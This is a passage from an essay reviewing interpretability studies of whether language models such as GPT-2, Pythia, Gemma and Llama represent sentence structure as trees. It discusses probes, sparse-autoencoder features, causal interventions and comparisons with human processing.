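‖*Bh*<sub>i</sub>‖² − 2(*Bh*<sub>i</sub>)·(*Bh*<sub>j</sub>) + ‖*Bh*<sub>j</sub>‖²

An attention head at word *i* can compute the middle term by comparing a query with a key. The first term is the same for every *j*, so it doesn't affect the attention weights. An earlier layer could store the last term in the vector at *j*. A head could therefore attend mostly to words nearby in the tree. Showing that a head does this would require an intervention, since a probe may read information the model never uses.

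### Revising a parse without changing earlier vectors

Eisape and colleagues asked how a left-to-right model could support such distances, since later words can't change its earlier vectors. They used sentences that begin "Even though the band left the party". If the sentence continues "I stayed", "the party" is what the band left, but if it continues "went on", "the party" is the subject of a new clause. Klein raises the same kind of problem with "To fish".

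Before GPT-2 processes "went", the structural probe links "party" to "left". GPT-2 then gives "went" a vector that lies between those of "left" and "party". "Party" is now closer to "went" than to "left", so the recovered tree links it to "went" and drops the old link. The vectors at "left" and "party" stay the same, so a tree recovered from a masked transformer can change without any change to the earlier vectors. However, the researchers' program, not GPT-2, finds the shortest set of links, and it would do so for any set of points.

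Eisape and colleagues sought more direct evidence by training probes to predict the steps of a parser that keeps unfinished phrases on a stack. One probe used the geometry of the structural probe. A second fed the vectors of the last two items on the stack into a small neural network. A third had no stack and attended to all the earlier words. The second probe gave the most accurate parses, and they conclude that GPT-2 probably has stack-like representations of syntax. But the second probe has its own stack, which it uses to keep track of unfinished phrases and select the two vectors to read. Its success shows that GPT-2's vectors would be useful to a parser with a stack, but doesn't show that GPT-2 has a stack itself.

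They then used the probes to edit GPT-2's activations, changing them in small steps so that a probe would give one parse a higher probability, and checked whether GPT-2 became more likely to continue the sentence in a way that fit that parse. It did when they used the second probe. In the best case, at an early layer of the smallest model, the continuation became about eight times as likely. Edits based on the other two probes did not have the expected effects. Eisape and colleagues acknowledge that even the successful effects are small in absolute terms. The edits also affected continuations that fit both parses or neither, in ways that were hard to interpret.

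The experiment therefore supports the claim that GPT-2 uses some information about which parse is right. It does not establish that the model stores this information as a tree, because changing one branch of a tree should leave everything else in place, and these edits did not clearly do that.

### Both readings at once

Hanna and Mueller examined similar sentences in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024). They mainly used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set (32,768 in this study). A feature often responds to something a person can recognise, such as the word "the" or the end of a subordinate clause.

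"After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, if "the bill" is the object of "signed", or with "was", if "the bill" is the subject of a new clause. Hanna and Mueller looked for the features that most influenced this choice in Pythia-70m, a very small transformer. Most of these features in the early layers detected single words, while many in the later layers detected subjects, objects or the ends of clauses.

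Pythia-70m normally prefers the comma. When Hanna and Mueller turned the subject features on at "bill", turned the object features off, and moved the end of the clause back to "signed", the model preferred "was". Doing the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen features had no effect. This is good evidence that the model uses information about subjects and objects, but it doesn't fully explain how the model makes the choice. On a scale where 1 means the selected features reproduce the model's preference exactly, they scored 3.48 for this type of sentence and 0.20 for the other type Hanna and Mueller analysed.

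Features for both readings were active at the same time. In each type of sentence, more than half of the features for each reading responded. This is consistent with a parser that keeps several analyses until later words rule some out, but also with a model that only adds up cues for and against a comma, which would not need to group the cues by reading.

Hanna and Mueller also tested whether the same features are used to answer questions about a complete sentence, such as whether the boy in it fed the chicken. Gemma-2-2b, a larger model from Google, answered 83 percent of the questions correctly for one type of sentence and 71 percent for the other. Yet almost none of the features that affected its answers had also affected its choice of the next word (an overlap of 0 and 0.2 percent). Changing the next-word features hardly affected its accuracy on the questions, and many of the features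 that did influence its answers simply made "Yes" or "No" more likely.

That matters for format, because a structure available as a tree should be usable for more than one operation. People's first reading of a sentence does affect how they later answer questions about it. After reading "The boy fed the chicken smiled", many people say that the boy fed the chicken, although the sentence means that someone fed it to him. Gemma may have a syntactic representation that the sparse autoencoders missed, but the features they did find were tied to predicting the next word.

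### One mechanism for several constructions

In "I know who the man liked", the object of "liked" is "who", which appears earlier in the sentence instead of after the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. Questions, relative clauses and several other constructions have fillers and gaps, and in many theories they share one underlying structure. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tests whether they also share one inside language models.

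They used pairs such as "I know who the man liked", which can end there, and "I know that the man liked", which needs an object such as "him". Let **s** be the activation vector at some position in the first sentence and **b** the vector at the same position in the second. The intervention replaces **b** with

**b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**)**a**

where **a** is a direction of length one that the researchers learn from examples. If **a** is (1, 0), **s** is (3, 1) and **b** is (−2, 5), the result is (3, 5). The first number now comes from the sentence with the gap, and the second is unchanged. If the model then ends the sentence after "liked", the direction carries information about the gap that the model uses.

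Boguraev and colleagues tested whether a direction learned from some filler–gap constructions would work for others. They learned directions from six of seven constructions and tried them on the seventh, using versions of Pythia with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. In the smallest model, the effect on the held-out constructions was significantly stronger than on two controls at every position they tested in single-clause sentences. One control was subject–verb agreement, which spans a similar distance but has no gap. The other involved the same choice of next word but no filler. The larger models gave similar results. Earlier, Howitt and colleagues had trained recurrent networks on particular filler–gap constructions and found little generalisation to others, though they looked only at the networks' behaviour.

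The transfer was weaker between sentences about people ("who") and sentences about things ("what"), even within one construction, although most accounts of English syntax treat the two alike. It tended to be stronger from common constructions to rare ones than the reverse. A direction learned from single-clause sentences also worked poorly in the middle of two-clause sentences, such as those containing "the man said that the boy liked". Its effect fell at the first verb and recovered towards the second.

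The models represent that a gap is still to come, and the same operation changes this expectation even in constructions it was not selected for. This is more transfer than a collection of separate patterns would predict. But the operation only switches the expectation on or off. It doesn't move the filler or record which phrase it is, so a running marker could support it. The weak transfer between clauses is also evidence against a tree format, in which the same operation should be available at every level. However, the verbs that introduce a second clause are unlike those in the training examples, which may explain part of the drop. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) continues this work by studying how models learn filler–gap constructions under conditions closer to a child's.

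### Grammatical features shared across languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found a different kind of generality in Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for 23 languages. For each language and each grammatical property, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a linear probe on the middle layer and found the 32 sparse-autoencoder features that most affected the probe's output.

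For some properties, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Removing every feature that at least two languages shared lowered the probes' average accuracy in Llama to 61 percent, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64 percent. To check that the features were not simply important for everything, Brinkmann and colleagues compared the features for different properties and found an average overlap of 14 percent. The overlap was higher for singular and masculine (41 percent), which many languages mark with a single ending or pronoun.

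These tests show what the probes use. To test the model itself, Brinkmann and colleagues had it translate sentences while they set one feature to a high or low value. This often changed the intended property of the translation, such as present tense to past, and usually left other properties unchanged. But the value sometimes had to be far outside the normal range, which could produce nonsense, and some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on what the model wrote.

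A plural feature that works in both English and Turkish represents something more abstract than an English word ending. This finding about content does not settle the format in which the model represents sentences, because two languages could share a feature for "plural" whether the model arranges their words in lists or in trees.

### How much a causal intervention can prove

Boguraev and colleagues use causal abstraction, a framework in which a researcher proposes an algorithm and a mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's variables. The proposal passes if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the matching state in the network always lead to matching outputs. This test seems to provide what an operational definition of format needs, but its strictness depends on the mapping. In 2025 Sutter and colleagues argued that with a sufficiently flexible mapping, almost any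 algorithm can pass.

Suppose a model always picks the right verb but has only a running marker for the subject's number, and someone claims that it builds trees. Different texts almost always leave a transformer in different states, so a flexible enough mapping can recover the text from the activations and parse it. To change the tree, the mapping replaces the activations with those from a text that has the new tree. The model then picks the right verb for the new tree, as it does for every text. The claim therefore passes every such test, even though the mapping built all the trees. Anderson's argument about mental images used the same method, translating propositions into pictures and back.

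The filler–gap result is informative because a mapping limited to one direction can't parse a sentence. But if a model stores a property in something like the pair of switches, no single direction will capture it, so failing to find a property this way is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Researchers can also fit the mapping on some cases and test it on others that differ in a relevant way, as Boguraev and colleagues did with the seventh construction. A mapping that does the parsing itself can still pass that test if it has learned enough grammar, so neither limiting the mapping nor testing it on different cases is enough alone.

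Swapping the subject of a sentence inside a model could provide evidence that the model represents the sentence as a tree. Suppose a model has read "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", and researchers replace its representation of the subject with that of "the roses in the vase" from another sentence. If the subject is available as a unit, everything that depends on it should change together. When asked what is on the table, the model should answer that the roses are, and if it continues the text, it should give facts about roses. It should still treat the sentence as being about a table in the present.

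The replacement should work for phrases that were not used to find it, including longer ones such as "the roses that the boy wants". It should also work for a phrase inside a larger phrase, so that replacing "the cabinet" with "the drawer" leaves "the keys" unchanged. It should fail, or work much less well, for fragments of the same length that are not phrases, such as "to the cabinet are". Without this control, a system that stored any run of neighbouring words could pass.

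The interventions above change a property, such as number, the presence of a gap or whether a noun is a subject, rather than exchanging a phrase in this way. Nodes in a tree can carry such properties, but so can simpler formats. Even if an intervention did exchange phrases, partial success would be hard to interpret. Boguraev and colleagues point out that people's grammar may be less rule-like than linguists suppose, so imperfect transfer could mean either that a model falls short of the human format or that the human format is itself approximate.

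### Similar geometry in models and people

The most direct comparisons between models and people concern the meanings of words. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave Llama-3-70B descriptions of objects and had it supply the word, like a dictionary in reverse. It gave exactly the intended word 80 percent of the time with one worked example and 89 percent with 24. The researchers measured how similar the model's vectors were for each pair of descriptions.

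These similarities correlated with human ratings at 0.78 on a standard list of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. In another test, people saw pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. The model's vectors predicted 52 percent of their choices and the older vectors predicted 43 percent, while guessing would be right a third of the time. Xu and colleagues also report that the model's representations align closely with patterns of human brain activity.

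This supports the claim that the model and people sort objects by many of the same features, but it doesn't establish that they represent those features in the same format. The comparison uses only how similar each pair of objects is, and very different representations can produce the same similarities. For example, a road atlas may contain both a map and a table of the distances between towns. The distances are the same in both, but a traveller can follow a route only on the map. Likewise, the two methods of clock arithmetic both place numbers around a circle but then perform different operations on them. Comparisons with brain activity are even harder to interpret, because researchers know much less about which operations the brain applies to the patterns they record.

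The comparison also leaves out syntax. Knowing whether "rose" is closer to "vase" or to "key" doesn't tell us whether "the roses in the vase" is a unit. Some evidence about processing is more relevant. Futrell and Mahowald cite 2025 work by Ryu and Lewis, which found that details of the transformer resemble models of the working memory people use to understand sentences. This resemblance concerns how a system retrieves earlier words, one of the operations that define a format.

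### Three readings of the evidence

Futrell and Mahowald hold that models represent hierarchical structure, and they cite the results across languages as a sign that these representations are abstract. In their view, linguistic theories describe real patterns that can appear in brains and networks, and models are useful for suggesting how a brain might implement them. The experiments support their claim about the kinds of structure in models for properties such as subject, object and gap, but less clearly for phrases as units.

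According to Futrell and Mahowald, Resnik doubts in his commentary that language models are useful as cognitive models at any of Marr's three levels. The physical implementation is obviously different, and matching people's behaviour isn't enough to draw conclusions about the algorithm that produces it. Interventions partly answer this objection, because they show which internal states affect a model's output. But they give evidence only about the model, and claiming that people use the same algorithm still requires comparable evidence about people. Most of the existing evidence about people comes from response times, errors and judgements.

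Lappin accepts that models match or exceed people on many linguistic tasks but argues that they do so differently. Models can keep a large context and refer back to any part of it, while people have limited memory and rely on filtering out what they don't need. This would explain why models do better than people on agreement in deeply nested sentences, and why a picture affects how they rate a sentence.

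The explanation is plausible, but it is about memory and attention, which can differ between systems that share a format. People also do better on nested sentences with pencil and paper, but we don't conclude that the paper has changed how they group words into phrases. A stronger sign of a different format would be a system that remembers every word of "the second blue ball" but can't reliably treat "blue ball" as a unit when looking for the second one.
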